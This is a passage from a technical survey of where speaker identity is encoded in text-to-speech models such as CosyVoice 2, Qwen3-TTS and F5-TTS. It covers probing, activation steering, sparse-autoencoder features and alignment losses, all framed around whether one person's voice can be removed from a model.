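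The boundary between the timbre and style inputs also depends partly on how the two terms are defined. Lee and colleagues point out that a husky voice could count as either. If the style route carries Ana's huskiness, blocking the timbre route would leave one of her more recognizable features intact.

In *DMP-TTS*, Yin, Qiang and colleagues (2025) tested four systems that can take timbre from one speaker and style from another source. When the style reference was a recording of a different person, IndexTTS2 scored 0.76 in similarity to the timbre speaker, and their own system, DMP-TTS, scored 0.72. CosyVoice 2 scored 0.80 and the first CosyVoice 0.68, but both received the style as a written description, so their inputs contained no conflicting voice.

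DMP-TTS accepts either a written description or a recording as style input, which allows a cleaner comparison. With a written description, its speaker similarity was 0.71, no better than with another speaker's recording. Yin and colleagues take this as a sign that the style recording leaked no timbre. A small leak could have gone unnoticed, however, because the test had only 100 utterances and measured similarity with Resemblyzer, which implements the GE2E embedding that Carbonneau and colleagues found highly sensitive to frequency balance.

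DMP-TTS also gives each input its own guidance strength:

$$\hat v = v(\varnothing) + s_{\text{text}}\big[v(x) - v(\varnothing)\big] + s_{\text{spk}}\big[v(x, s) - v(x)\big] + s_{\text{style}}\big[v(x, s, y) - v(x, s)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the text, $s$ the timbre input and $y$ the style input. Raising $s_{\text{spk}}$ generally made the output sound more like the timbre speaker. Lowering it would weaken the copying of every speaker, so weakening only the copying of Ana's voice would require a separate detector to recognize her first.

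The corresponding conflict test in CosyVoice 2 would give Ana's tokens to the language model and Ben's embedding, spectrogram and reference tokens to the flow model. If the paper is right about what each model controls, the output should have Ben's timbre with much of Ana's accent and rhythm.

### Copied voices and stored voices

FC-TTS scores 0.60 on speakers it never heard in training, compared with 0.71 for genuine recordings. Its weights can't contain those people's voices, so they must contain a general procedure for copying the voice in the input. For such a speaker, "deleting the voice from the weights" can only mean changing how the procedure responds to that voice.

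This argument doesn't extend to a voice that fills hundreds of hours of the training data. ZONOS2 trained without a speaker embedding for 92,500 of its 112,500 steps. During those steps, it learned to predict speech from text and earlier audio. A model trained to match its data should give more probability to voices that occur more often. If Ana narrated a large share of the audiobooks, the model could tend toward her voice even without a reference.

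Models sometimes produce voices that nobody requested. *FunAudioLLM* (2024) reports "speaker leaking" in ChatTTS, an open generator that unexpectedly inserted filler words in another speaker's voice. That voice presumably came from the model's learned weights. This shows that weights can supply an unrequested voice, but not that they can supply a particular person's voice.

One way to look for a stored voice is to generate speech with no reference, or with a very short or noisy one, and check whether the output drifts more toward speakers who appear often in the training data than toward comparable speakers who don't appear in it. Training on a voice doesn't guarantee a close copy of it. DMP-TTS scored below IndexTTS2 even though Yin and colleagues drew the test clips from DMP-TTS's own training data. However, IndexTTS2 had far more training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect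 of having trained on the test speakers. The results on seen and unseen opt-out speakers, in the sections on activation and weight edits, give more direct evidence about that effect.

Systems with built-in voices store information about a speaker in one of at least two places. CosyVoice 2's developers fine-tuned the model on several speakers at once and put a tag such as "Speaker A" before the text. The language model needs no reference tokens or transcript, because the fine-tuned weights connect the tag with that speaker's way of talking. About 400 recordings per speaker were enough for reasonably good results. The developers also clustered each speaker's embeddings to keep the timbre stable, which suggests the flow model still depends on a stored embedding.

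MiniMax-Speech's "professional voice cloning" tunes only the speaker vector on recordings of the target speaker and leaves the backbone unchanged. At generation, the tuned vector replaces the speaker encoder's output.

| Kind of voice | What the operator stores | What deleting it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| copied from a clip | nothing, unless it keeps the clip | the ability to copy the voice from another clip |
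| tuned speaker vector | one vector | the same ability |
| tag learned by fine-tuning | changes to the weights, and probably an embedding | cloning from a clip, if the system offers it |
| frequent voice in the training data | possibly a tendency in the weights | unknown |

Of these, a stored vector is the easiest to delete, and a learned tag is the most like a fact stored in a language model's weights. Deleting either would satisfy someone who wants a built-in voice withdrawn, but it wouldn't stop a zero-shot system from copying the same person's voice again.

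SIM scores from systems that cannot clone voices show roughly what to expect for unrelated speakers. In Clark and colleagues' benchmark, two commercial systems that they list as unable to clone scored 0.07 and 0.13 against the English references, while ZONOS2 scored 0.79. Against the Chinese references, the same two systems scored about 0.37. A SIM of 0.37 after an edit could therefore be close to the level for unrelated voices in Chinese but well above it in English.

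### Why blocking one route may not be enough

If an operator edits CosyVoice 2's language model so that it no longer responds to Ana's reference tokens, the output should still have her timbre, because the flow model still receives her embedding and spectrogram. Editing only the flow model could leave her accent and rhythm in the output, because the tokens it receives may already contain them.

A single path can also reintroduce the voice after an edit removes it. In DiFlow-TTS, block 7 receives Ana's vector again even if her voice is removed from the residual stream after block 6. In F5-TTS, an edit to the new frames leaves the reference frames intact, and later blocks can attend to them. The solver also supplies the reference again at every flow step. In a backbone that predicts codec tokens, speech already generated in Ana's voice becomes context for what follows, so an edit that begins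 late may not remove her voice from the rest.

Guidance can strengthen whatever part of the reference voice reaches the model. CosyVoice 2's guided velocity is the unconditional prediction plus 1.7 times the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions. When Lee and Choi turned guidance off throughout, SIM was three to six points lower, so guidance normally strengthens the voice there. It would also strengthen a trace of Ana's voice from an unblocked input. This may not apply to F5-TTS, where one setting controls guidance for the text and the reference together. According to *X-Voice* (2026), a multilingual system built on F5-TTS, stronger guidance there improves pronunciation but reduces similarity.

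Some inputs don't require a recording at generation time. *TTSonic* can produce a speaker embedding from a written description, and MiniMax-Speech has a similar feature. Tuned vectors are a more serious problem for voice removal. If an operator changed only the speaker encoder to make it fail on Ana's clips, someone with her recordings and the model's weights could still search directly for a vector that reproduces her voice.

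An operator who controls the whole service can avoid much of this by comparing each uploaded clip with Ana's voice before any part of the generator receives it, so that one check covers every route that starts from the clip. Like an edit inside the model, the check would need to tell Ana from similar speakers. It would offer no protection once the weights are public, because users could run the generator without it.

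## Speaker information in the layers of autoregressive token predictors

In a codec-token generator, a reference voice passes through a backbone of 24 to 36 layers before it can affect any new speech. Diwan and colleagues studied what those layers encode in all six models listed in the first section. They focused on the smaller Qwen3-TTS, examining layers 3, 9, 14, 19 and 26 of 28, and examined one layer, about two thirds of the way up, in each of the other five.

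### Reading properties of speech from the backbone

Diwan and colleagues ran real recordings and their transcripts through each model and stored the residual stream at the speech tokens. The recordings came to 3,300 hours under about 151,000 speaker IDs, and 15% of the IDs stayed out of the data used to fit features. A layer-19 activation in Qwen3-TTS is a list of 1,024 unlabelled numbers, so they described it in three other ways:

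- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies a dictionary of 4,096 features, at most 96 of them active at each token.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the average activations of utterances vary most.
- Random directions, also 4,096 at this layer, serve as a control.

They then tested how well each set of features predicts 76 properties, or "concepts", none of which is speaker identity. Software measured 55 of them, including high and low pitch, energy, noise, speaking rate, formants (the resonances of the vocal tract), gender, accent and emotion. People had labelled the other 21, such as husky, nasal, British and whispered.

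For each concept, a logistic-regression probe received either all the features in a set or only the two whose averages differed most between recordings with and without the concept. The score starts from F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and rescales it so that a classifier that always answers "yes" gets zero:

$$\mathrm{nF1} = \frac{\mathrm{F1} - \mathrm{F1}_{\text{yes}}}{1 - \mathrm{F1}_{\text{yes}}}$$

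When half the recordings have the concept, always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.67, so a probe with an F1 of 0.90 scores 0.70.

At layer 19, duration, energy, pitch, spectral tilt (the balance of low and high frequencies) and gender were among the easiest concepts to predict from all SAE features. Two features were enough to predict pitch, energy or gender well, but speaking rate, accent and many spectral properties needed many more. Among the human labels, only accents and some styles were recoverable, which seems to exclude most of the words people use for the texture of a voice.

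The measured concepts could already be read from early layers, though prediction from two features peaked at layer 19 for these concepts and at layer 26 for the human labels. The early layers may contain this information simply because the backbone's input for each past frame combines the tokens of all 16 levels, which already carry the recording's pitch, energy and timbre. A probe could be detecting a trace of that input that no later layer uses, like the idle copy in network A of the constructed example.

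Gender is also a poor proxy for speaker identity. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) used linear probes to track both through the 48 layers of Gemma-4-12B, a language model that accepts audio input. Speaker identity was most decodable in the early to middle layers and much less decodable after that, while gender and pitch remained more decodable.

### The gap between probing and steering

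To find out which features affect the output, Diwan and colleagues pushed the residual stream along the same two features during generation:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \lambda\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)\sum_{j=1}^{2} s_j\,\sigma_j\,d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $\sigma_j$ is the usual spread of its values, $s_j$ is +1 if the concept goes with high values and −1 if it goes with low values, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the intervention. The factor in brackets shrinks to zero over the expected length $T$ of the utterance. Without it, the intervention's effect built up in Qwen3-TTS, and pitch, for example, could keep rising during the utterance.

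They steered toward each of the 55 measured concepts on the same 100 pairs of reference and text. Target change is the median change in the intended direction, divided by the range that covers the middle 90% of real recordings. For example, if that range is 150 Hz for mean pitch and the median change is 30 Hz, target change is 0.2. Off-target change is the same measure, ignoring direction, for concepts that should stay the same, excluding any that normally vary with the target.

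In Qwen3-TTS, steering worked well for energy, noise, pitch, and several spectral and voice-quality measures. SAE features produced mostly small changes in accent and emotion. They caused less off-target change than PCA, and a direction computed from labelled examples caused the least. In Higgs TTS 2, however, SAE features barely changed pitch, while PCA and the labelled direction did change it. In Higgs TTS 3, SAE features severely degraded the speech.

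How well two features predicted a concept was a poor guide to how much steering them would change it. Across the 55 concepts, the rank correlation between these two measures was 0.20 at layer 19 of Qwen3-TTS, 0.22 at layer 26, and −0.07 and 0.00 in the two Fish models. For example, duration was easy to predict at layer 19 but hardly changed under steering, while steering did change spectral centroid, a measure of how bright a sound is, at layer 26, where it was hard to predict.

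Gender was one of the easiest concepts to read, but at layer 19 it ranked in the lower half of the 55 concepts for target change, in both directions. The use of a median may partly explain this. If about half the reference voices were male, their probability of sounding male could hardly rise, so the median could stay near zero even if every female voice changed.

The gap between prediction and steering was clearest for the random directions. When all features were available, these directions predicted the measured concepts better than SAE features did in all six models, but steering along them had almost no effect.

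This can happen because a probe can add up thousands of weak clues, while a push uses only two directions. Together, 4,096 random directions preserve everything a linear probe could find in an average activation of 1,024 numbers. But suppose one direction in the residual stream controls pitch. A random direction in 1,024 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with it, and the best of 4,096 has about 0.12. A push along that best direction moves the activation toward higher pitch only 12% as far as an equal push along the pitch direction, and nearly all of the rest of the push goes into unrelated directions.

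A successful probe therefore doesn't establish premise 2 of the argument for editing, that the model uses the site. Even if the model does use it, the direction that best predicts a property may not be the one that changes that property.

### Speaking rate: readable everywhere, changeable in a few layers

Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, also found that speaking rate can be decoded from layers where steering barely changes it. They made slow and fast versions of recordings with an algorithm that changes tempo but not pitch or timbre, and used the difference between the average activations as a direction for rate. In Qwen3-TTS, CosyVoice 2 and MOSS-TTS, a probe could separate slow from fast speech almost perfectly at nearly every depth. Steering changed the rate only in a band of layers around the middle,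 with hardly any effect in the shallowest ones. In Qwen3-TTS, it worked best at layer 14, which may help explain why duration didn't change in Diwan and colleagues' test at layer 19 of the same model.

They also compared two ways of applying the direction $\hat v$. With $s(h)$ as the activation's present position along $\hat v$, $k$ as the requested intensity and $\Delta$ as its unit, the two rules are

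$$h \leftarrow h + k\Delta\,\hat v \ \ \text{(additive)}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \big(k\Delta - s(h)\big)\,\hat v \ \ \text{(clamp)}$$

The additive rule applies the same push at every token, even after the speech has reached the requested rate. Each new token becomes part of the context for the next, so the pushes accumulate. The clamp sets the position to a fixed value, so its correction falls to zero once the activation reaches that value. The table gives results for a strong request to slow down, tested on one 17-word sentence in 20 to 50 voices.

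| Model | SIM unsteered | SIM additive | SIM clamp | WER unsteered | WER additive | WER clamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 6.6% | 86.1% | 8.6% |
| MOSS-TTS | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 13.5% | 40.6% | 9.1% |
| CosyVoice 2 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 7.3% | 55.3% | 16.2% |

In Qwen3-TTS, an edit meant to change only tempo lowered speaker similarity (SIM) from 0.71 to 0.10, about the score of an unrelated speaker. But the speech had also broken down, and 92% of the outputs never ended, so the low SIM alone does not show that the edit removed the voice. For moderate rate changes that a user might request, both rules kept SIM within 0.11 of its starting value on a public test set of 1,088 utterances.

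### The same gap for speaker identity

In *Decodability Is Not Controllability*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to change who was speaking, which neither of those studies did. They used two systems that generate speech step by step as continuous vectors instead of codec tokens. In the first, VoxCPM2, they edited activations in an eight-layer transformer that passes its output to a flow-matching decoder, using 60 ordered pairs drawn from 30 speakers. For a pair such as Ana and Ben, they gave the system Ana's reference and added Ben's activations minus Ana's at the reference positions. At normal strength, this edit amounts to activation patching.

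An edit succeeded if the output moved closer to Ben and ended up closer to him than to Ana. Zheng and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 7.

| Layer | Probe accuracy on the speaker | Change in SIM to Ben | Successful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7% | +0.326 | 60 of 60 |
| 3 | 96.3% | +0.227 | 52 of 60 |
| 7 | 97.0% | 0.000 | 0 of 60 |

The speaker was easiest to identify at layer 7, but editing the reference positions there had no effect. Only the last position in the sequence passes from layer 7 to the decoder, so a change at the reference positions cannot reach it. Layer 5 is more informative because two more layers of attention follow it, but in a smaller test the edit succeeded there for none of 25 pairs. The edit also doesn't change what the edited layer and those below it had already stored for the reference, so later steps can still read Ana's voice from them.

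Edits to the last position reach the decoder directly from layer 7, and a probe identified the speaker there with 93.3% accuracy, but only 7 of 60 pairs succeeded and word errors increased. The comparison may slightly understate how well editing that position works, because Zheng and colleagues kept the total size of every edit the same, so a single position received an edit sized for the whole reference.

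At layer 0, the edit toward Ben lowered SIM to Ana by 0.467. An orthogonal edit of equal size lowered it by 0.195 without moving toward Ben. In 72.3% of comparisons, listeners judged the edit aimed at the target speaker to be closer to that speaker than the orthogonal edit. Any disturbance to the reference activations thus weakens the original voice somewhat, but reaching a particular other voice requires an edit in the right direction.

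The second system, dots.tts, has a 28-layer backbone and also sends a speaker embedding straight to the network that produces the sound. A probe on the backbone's last position identified the speaker with up to 53% accuracy (chance is about 3%), but no backbone edit succeeded for any of the 60 pairs. Disabling the speaker embedding lowered SIM to the reference speaker from 0.849 to 0.006. Zheng and colleagues give no word error rate for this test, so some of the drop could come from damaged speech. Still, premise 4 fails in dots.tts, because the speaker embedding kept supplying the original voice regardless of changes to the backbone.

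### Features that respond to groups of voices

A list of known concepts can't reveal whether a backbone has a feature for one particular person. Diwan and colleagues therefore also examined SAE features without deciding in advance what to look for. For each of 500 random layer-19 features in Qwen3-TTS, they played five utterances that strongly activated it and five that didn't to Gemini 3.5 Flash, a language model that accepts audio, and asked what distinguished them. A feature counted as validated if it passed three tests:

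- Coherence: Gemini could pick the one non-activating clip out of eleven in at least three of five attempts.
- Label fit: the description sorted 20 new clips with at least 75% accuracy.
- Stability: new descriptions of the feature, from the same clips and from different ones, mostly agreed with the original.

Of the 500 SAE features, 92 passed validation, compared with 17 random directions and one PCA component. Extending the search to all 3,583 features with enough examples brought the total to 684. The descriptions helped human listeners less than they helped Gemini. Listeners sorted clips correctly 64.4% of the time using descriptions of validated features and 51.0% of the time using descriptions of the others, compared with 50% for guessing.

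Diwan and colleagues grouped the first 92 by hand, and 72 of them described clusters of speakers with similar timbre and accent. Of these, 37 were for male narrators and synthetic-sounding reading voices, 14 were for female voices such as British narrators and breathy storytellers, and 21 were for other types, such as gravelly male voices and sports commentators. The wider search found finer distinctions within these types, along with laughter, background music and reverberation.

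None of this shows that any feature represents a single person. The stored examples that activated a validated feature came from a median of 26 speaker IDs. The number of people may be smaller, because two of the corpora can give one person several IDs. Emilia assigns IDs separately in each batch, and MSP-Podcast gives every utterance by an unidentified speaker its own ID.

A second analysis grouped each feature's activating utterances by speaker embedding. For 518 of the 4,096 features, the utterances fell into only one or two groups. These are the best candidates for features that respond to one person, but each group could just as well contain several people who sound alike. Features with at most five groups made up 19.5% of eligible features and 63.7% of validated ones. Diwan and colleagues mention two possible explanations, that timbre takes up much of the model's capacity or that it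 is easier for Gemini to describe than other properties.

A feature specific to Ana would have to be active in most of her recordings and in few of anyone else's. Suppose a feature is strongly active in 90 of Ana's 100 recordings and in ten recordings by each of 25 other people. Only 26% of the recordings where it is strongly active are Ana's, and switching it off would affect all 26 voices. Diwan and colleagues didn't measure this for individual speakers.

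The SAE also couldn't have had a separate feature for every speaker, because it had only 4,096 features and its training recordings came from about 128,000 speaker IDs. A combination of features could still single out one voice, just as "gravelly", "British" and "slow" together describe fewer people than any one of them does. The study doesn't show whether such a combination could control a voice, because it didn't steer the cluster features or measure the speaker similarity of any steered speech.

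### What the backbone leaves to later stages

All of these measurements come from backbones, and in two of the designs other networks do much of the work on timbre.

Diwan and colleagues didn't examine the five-layer module in Qwen3-TTS that predicts every level after the first. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* describes a codec modelled on Mimi, and exchanging level 1 in Mimi changed the sound very little. If Qwen3-TTS's codec behaves the same way, the five-layer module predicts most of the tokens that make a voice recognizable.

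The module still needs information about whose voice to produce. The technical report describes the module only briefly, but two similar 16-level systems give more detail. In *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026), the small predictor receives the backbone's hidden state and the level-1 token, then generates the other levels one after another. *M5-TTS* (2026) describes the same order and adds that the small predictor's memory is reset at every frame. With those inputs, the small predictor can access the reference only through the backbone, so the backbone's final state must contain whatever information about the voice the predictor needs.

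If Qwen3-TTS works like this, a backbone edit can affect all 16 levels. The results suggest that it does, because steering the backbone changed the output's energy and pitch, which level 1 alone probably couldn't do. It is still unknown how the module turns the backbone's state into timbre, and whether an edit inside the module could remove a voice with less harm to the words.

Diwan and colleagues found energy and spectral properties harder to predict from CosyVoice 2's backbone than from the others, while duration and speaking rate remained easy to predict. This is expected if the language model handles words and timing and the flow stage adds much of the timbre. Verdini and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, since additive steering badly garbled CosyVoice 2's words but lowered speaker similarity (SIM) only from 0.81 to 0.73.

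The weaker probe results don't prove it, however. CosyVoice 2's language model takes in only "semantic" tokens, so it may have little energy information regardless of what the flow model does. Diwan and colleagues also probed only one of its layers, and a probe on the language model can't measure what the flow model contributes.

Newer systems may not divide the work this way. *The Evolving Bottleneck in Speech Generation* (2026) describes how the first three CosyVoice versions pass tokens from the language model to the flow model, whereas Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS passes the language model's hidden states. Hidden states can hold acoustic detail that tokens would lose, so editing the language model might affect timbre more in Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS than in CosyVoice 2.

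### A gender feature in CosyVoice 3

In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features at several of the 24 layers of CosyVoice 3's language model. They sorted the features by whether each responded to text, to speech or to both. Features that responded mainly to speech made up 65% to 76% of the total between layers 16 and 20. In the final layer, 83% responded mainly to text.

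At layer 20, they found that feature 11402 responds to cues about the speaker's gender. To steer with it, they encoded each activation with the SAE, changed that one feature and decoded the result back into the residual stream. They tested this on 40 reference voices with 10 texts each. A classifier gave the unsteered speech an average probability of 0.629 of being male. Steering raised this to 0.944 in one direction and lowered it to 0.063 in the other. The shift appeared with both male and female references.

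The speaker-gender information at this site therefore has a causal effect on the output. The push was 50 times the feature's usual activation scale, which may be why the effect is much larger than the average changes Diwan and colleagues obtained in CosyVoice 2 with pushes of normal size.

Koriagin and colleagues don't report speaker similarity, so it is unknown whether the edit preserved the speaker's identity. The output could have been a higher- or lower-pitched version of the same person's voice, or a typical male or female voice with little of the reference left in it. Decoding from the SAE may also have changed the voice, because at layer 20 the SAE reproduces only about 82% of the variance in the activations. It is also unclear whether they edited the reference tokens, because the paper's main text says these stayed unchanged, while its appendix describes applying the edit to them.

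The result is surprising for a hybrid. If the flow model received its usual speaker embedding and reference spectrogram, both still described the original speaker, but the language model's tokens were enough to reverse the perceived gender. Those tokens may carry more information about the voice than the separate roles of the two models in CosyVoice 2 would suggest. Alternatively, the classifier may respond mainly to pitch and intonation. Scoring the steered speech for similarity to the reference speaker and to other speakers of each gender would help distinguish between these explanations.

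### Accent and speaker similarity in Qwen3-TTS

Yang and Hansen (2026), in *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech*, did measure speaker similarity. They wanted Qwen3-TTS to clone Mandarin-accented speakers of English without the accent. They generated speech from references by four such speakers and four Americans, and took the difference between the two groups' average activations at layer $l$ as the accent direction $v_l$. During generation they subtracted it and restored the activation's original length:

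$$a_l \leftarrow (a_l - \alpha v_l)\,\frac{\lVert a_l \rVert}{\lVert a_l - \alpha v_l \rVert}$$

With only eight speakers, such a direction also reflects the identities of those particular speakers. To reduce this effect, Yang and Hansen randomly altered the pitch, formants and frequency balance of about 70% of the references. This preserved the voice slightly better, raising SIM from 0.75 to 0.76 in the larger model.

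They steered one layer at a time, at layers 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 27, counting from zero. The table shows two of these layers at $\alpha = 1$.

| Model | Layer steered | Classified as Mandarin-accented | Classified as American | SIM | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | none | 82.1% | 0.0% | 0.85 | 3.98% |
| 0.6B | 10 | 4.4% | 94.7% | 0.72 | 3.18% |
| 0.6B | 15 | 1.8% | 97.3% | 0.73 | 2.64% |
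| 1.7B | none | 83.9% | 1.1% | 0.84 | 3.40% |
| 1.7B | 10 | 18.1% | 79.9% | 0.76 | 2.63% |
| 1.7B | 15 | 9.5% | 88.7% | 0.76 | 2.24% |

Of the seven layers tested, layers 15 and 20 gave the best balance between removing the accent and preserving the voice. Steering the early and top layers preserved the voice better but changed the accent less. No layer fully changed the accent without reducing speaker similarity.

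Some of the lost similarity comes from the verifier, because its speaker embeddings respond to accent. A successful change of accent therefore lowers SIM even if the timbre stays the same. Yang and Hansen estimated the directions in the embeddings that separate accents and removed them before comparing voices. In the larger model, this reduced the fall in SIM from 0.08 to 0.06 with one verifier and from 0.18 to 0.13 with another. Roughly a quarter of the loss came from the verifiers' sensitivity to accent, and the rest reflects other changes in the voice.

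Those changes were small enough that the speaker usually remained recognizable. After the correction, the two verifiers accepted 99.1% and 95.4% of the larger model's steered outputs as the reference speaker. For the smaller model, the stricter verifier accepted 88.2% of steered outputs, down from 99.6% without steering. Thirteen listeners rated the similarity of timbre after steering above 4.1 out of 5.

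Doubling the strength to $\alpha = 2$ removed more of the accent, but similarity fell much further, producing what Yang and Hansen call a "drastic speaker identity change". When the steering was applied in early layers, the model also often failed to finish the utterance. They suggest that such strong steering moves the activations far from the values produced by the reference speaker's speech.

Their formula shows why this would happen with almost any direction. As $\alpha$ grows, $\alpha v_l$ outweighs $a_l$, and the edited activation turns toward $-v_l$, which is the same for every speaker and every token. Information about the individual voice becomes a smaller share of the activation at that layer, as does everything else the activation held. To show that an edit at some layer removes Ana's voice specifically, researchers would need to compare it with equally large edits in unrelated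 directions, as Zheng and colleagues did, and check that those preserve her voice.

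## Speaker information across layers and steps of flow-matching models

A flow network's input changes from noise to speech during generation, so the same layer may represent a voice clearly at one step and barely at another. Li and colleagues mapped speaker information jointly across layers and steps, then used the map to design a training method.

### Comparing a layer with a speaker encoder

They used centered kernel nearest-neighbor alignment (CKNNA), a measure from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), a paper on whether different networks come to represent the world in similar ways. CKNNA is high when the same items are most alike in both representations. It tests the third sense of "encoded", similarity in geometry, without a trained probe.

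Li and colleagues used 500 audiobook utterances by 37 speakers. For each one they averaged a layer's activations over time, giving a vector $\phi_i$, and took a speaker embedding $\psi_i$ of the reference from a speaker-verification network. The score starts from the similarity of every pair of utterances in each space, centered by subtracting an average:

$$\bar K_{ij} = \phi_i \cdot \phi_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{l} \phi_i \cdot \phi_l, \qquad \bar L_{ij} = \psi_i \cdot \psi_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{l} \psi_i \cdot \psi_l$$

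It then counts only pairs that are close in both spaces:

$$\mathrm{Align}(K,L) = \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} a_{ij}\,\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{CKNNA} = \frac{\mathrm{Align}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Align}(K,K)\,\mathrm{Align}(L,L)}}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is 1 if utterance $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbors of utterance $i$ in both spaces, and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose there are two recordings by each of four speakers, $k = 1$, and every pair of nearest neighbors has a centered similarity of 1. In the speaker encoder, each recording's nearest neighbor is the other one by the same person. In a layer, this is also true for two of the speakers, but the other four recordings are paired by sentence. The layer and the encoder then give the same nearest neighbor for four of the eight recordings, so the numerator is 4, both terms under the root are 8, and the score is 0.5.

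Li and colleagues don't state their $k$, which affects both the size of the score and what it measures. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) reports that raising $k$ always raised CKNNA but barely changed the ranking of the scientific models it compared, so Li and colleagues' ranking of layers is probably more reliable than their scores. Each speaker had 13 or 14 utterances on average. With $k = 10$, nearly all of an utterance's neighbors in the speaker encoder could be by the same person, and the score would mostly measure whether a layer groups recordings by speaker. With $k = 100$, most neighbors would be by other people, and the score would also depend on which voices the layer represents as similar. Only the score with $k = 100$ would be of much use for judging how well a layer separates Ana from people who sound like her.

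### High scores in early steps, low scores in final layers

In the converged baseline model, CKNNA was highest in the first flow steps, when the input is mostly noise. It also varied between layers and was particularly low in the final ones. Li and colleagues interpret the high early values as a sign that flow matching determines global properties, such as who is speaking, before it adds detail.

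The early peak may have a simpler cause. At the first step the noisy spectrogram contains no speech, so all speaker information has to come from the conditions. Averaging over time cancels most of the frame-to-frame noise but preserves the voice, which stays the same across frames. One of the conditions in Li and colleagues' model is a speaker embedding. A layer that merely passed this embedding along could score well against another verification network's embeddings even if later layers never used it, as with $h$ in network A of the constructed example.

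Nor does a low score in the final layers mean that the voice is missing there. Those layers produce the velocity, and at any flow time the current spectrogram and the velocity together determine the model's estimate of the finished speech:

$$\hat x_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t, t, c)$$

At the start, $x_t$ is pure noise, so any information about Ana's voice in the estimate must come from the velocity. The final layers must carry that information, but in a form suited to generating a spectrogram, and that form needn't place similar speakers close together.

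To check CKNNA, Li and colleagues compared it with SIM across training checkpoints and found a strong linear correlation. But both numbers should rise as a model improves, so the correlation doesn't show that a higher-scoring layer has more control over the voice than the layer next to it. Li and colleagues also give no score for shuffled speakers, and such baselines can matter. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), similarity between video and language models held up after calibration when the measure compared only nearest neighbors, but fell when it used a broader kernel comparison. CKNNA combines elements of both kinds of measure.

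### Training layers to match a speaker embedding

The training method, time-layer adaptive speaker alignment (TLA-SA), adds a loss that pushes intermediate layers toward a speaker embedding. For each layer $i$, a small network called an adapter tries to predict the embedding from the time-averaged activations, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ measures the mismatch. Another small network receives the flow time and outputs one weight per layer:

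$$w(t) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{MLP}(t)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{TLA-SA}} = \sum_i w_i(t)\,\mathcal{L}_i - \alpha\,H\big(w(t)\big)$$

The entropy $H$ is largest when all layers have equal weight, so the last term discourages the network from relying on a single layer. Li and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.01$ and added half of this loss to the usual flow-matching loss.

They first tested it on LibriTTS, 585 hours of English audiobook speech, using a hybrid model based on CosyVoice 2. The table includes two earlier alignment methods.

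| Method | Adapts to flow step | Adapts to layer | SIM, WavLM | SIM, ERes2Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No speaker alignment | no | no | 0.510 | 0.571 |
| TRA | yes | no | 0.513 | 0.573 |
| Speech Align | no | yes | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| TLA-SA | yes | yes | 0.538 | 0.596 |

In a flow model without a language model, TLA-SA raised the WavLM score from 0.398 to 0.458. Its loss uses a WavLM-based verifier, so the WavLM scores may be biased in its favor. ERes2Net is a fairer measure, and the gain it measures in the hybrid is nearly the same.

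On 100,000 hours of Chinese and English speech, the average gain was 0.030 with WavLM and 0.021 with ERes2Net, while word and character error rates rose by less than 0.1 percentage points. Training also reached a given WavLM score 2.9 times faster. Twelve speech experts rated similarity to the reference at 4.17 out of 5, up from 4.07, though they heard only 20 pairs of utterances.

The method clearly helps, but the improvement doesn't show which layers encode the speaker's voice. A loss at layer 5 changes the weights of layers 1 to 5, and the layers above adjust to their new input during training, so the improvement could come from any layer.

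### Why the learned weights and the alignment score disagree

After training, the largest weights were in the shallower layers and at later flow steps, whereas CKNNA had peaked at early steps. Li and colleagues interpret the larger weights as a sign that those regions are more critical for speaker identity and need stronger supervision. This is hard to reconcile with their explanation of the early peak.

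Part of the disagreement comes from the softmax, which makes the weights sum to one across layers at every flow step. Late steps therefore can't receive more total weight than early ones. With 12 layers, for example, an early step might have a weight of 0.083 on each layer, while a late step has 0.40 on each of two shallow layers and 0.02 on each of the other ten. The late step's largest weights are higher only because its weight is concentrated on fewer layers.

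The loss also determines what a large weight means. The network that sets the weights can lower the loss by shifting weight toward layers where the mismatch is already small. With the mismatches held fixed, the best weights are

$$w_i \propto \exp(-\mathcal{L}_i / \alpha)$$

At $\alpha = 0.01$, a layer whose mismatch is 0.02 lower than another's gets about seven times the weight. The formula therefore gives large weights to layers from which the speaker embedding is easy to predict, rather than to layers that predict it poorly.

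That would explain why the weights favor shallow layers at late steps. At $t = 0.9$ in training, $x_t$ is 90% real recording and 10% noise, so the first layers receive the speaker's voice almost clean. At early steps, the voice comes only from the conditions, and several layers may be about equally good at predicting the embedding. The early CKNNA peak would then be compatible with the weights at late steps.

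Two other differences could contribute. An adapter can extract speaker information from a small part of a layer's activations, whereas CKNNA compares whole vectors. The CKNNA map also comes from a model trained without the speaker loss, while the weights come from a model trained with it. To determine whether early or late steps control the voice, researchers would have to change the activations or inputs at one step and measure how the output changes.

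### Changing the first step

Lee and Choi made this kind of change to guidance instead of activations. They found that guidance on the first step caused most of the loss in speaker similarity when CosyVoice 2 uses two flow steps.

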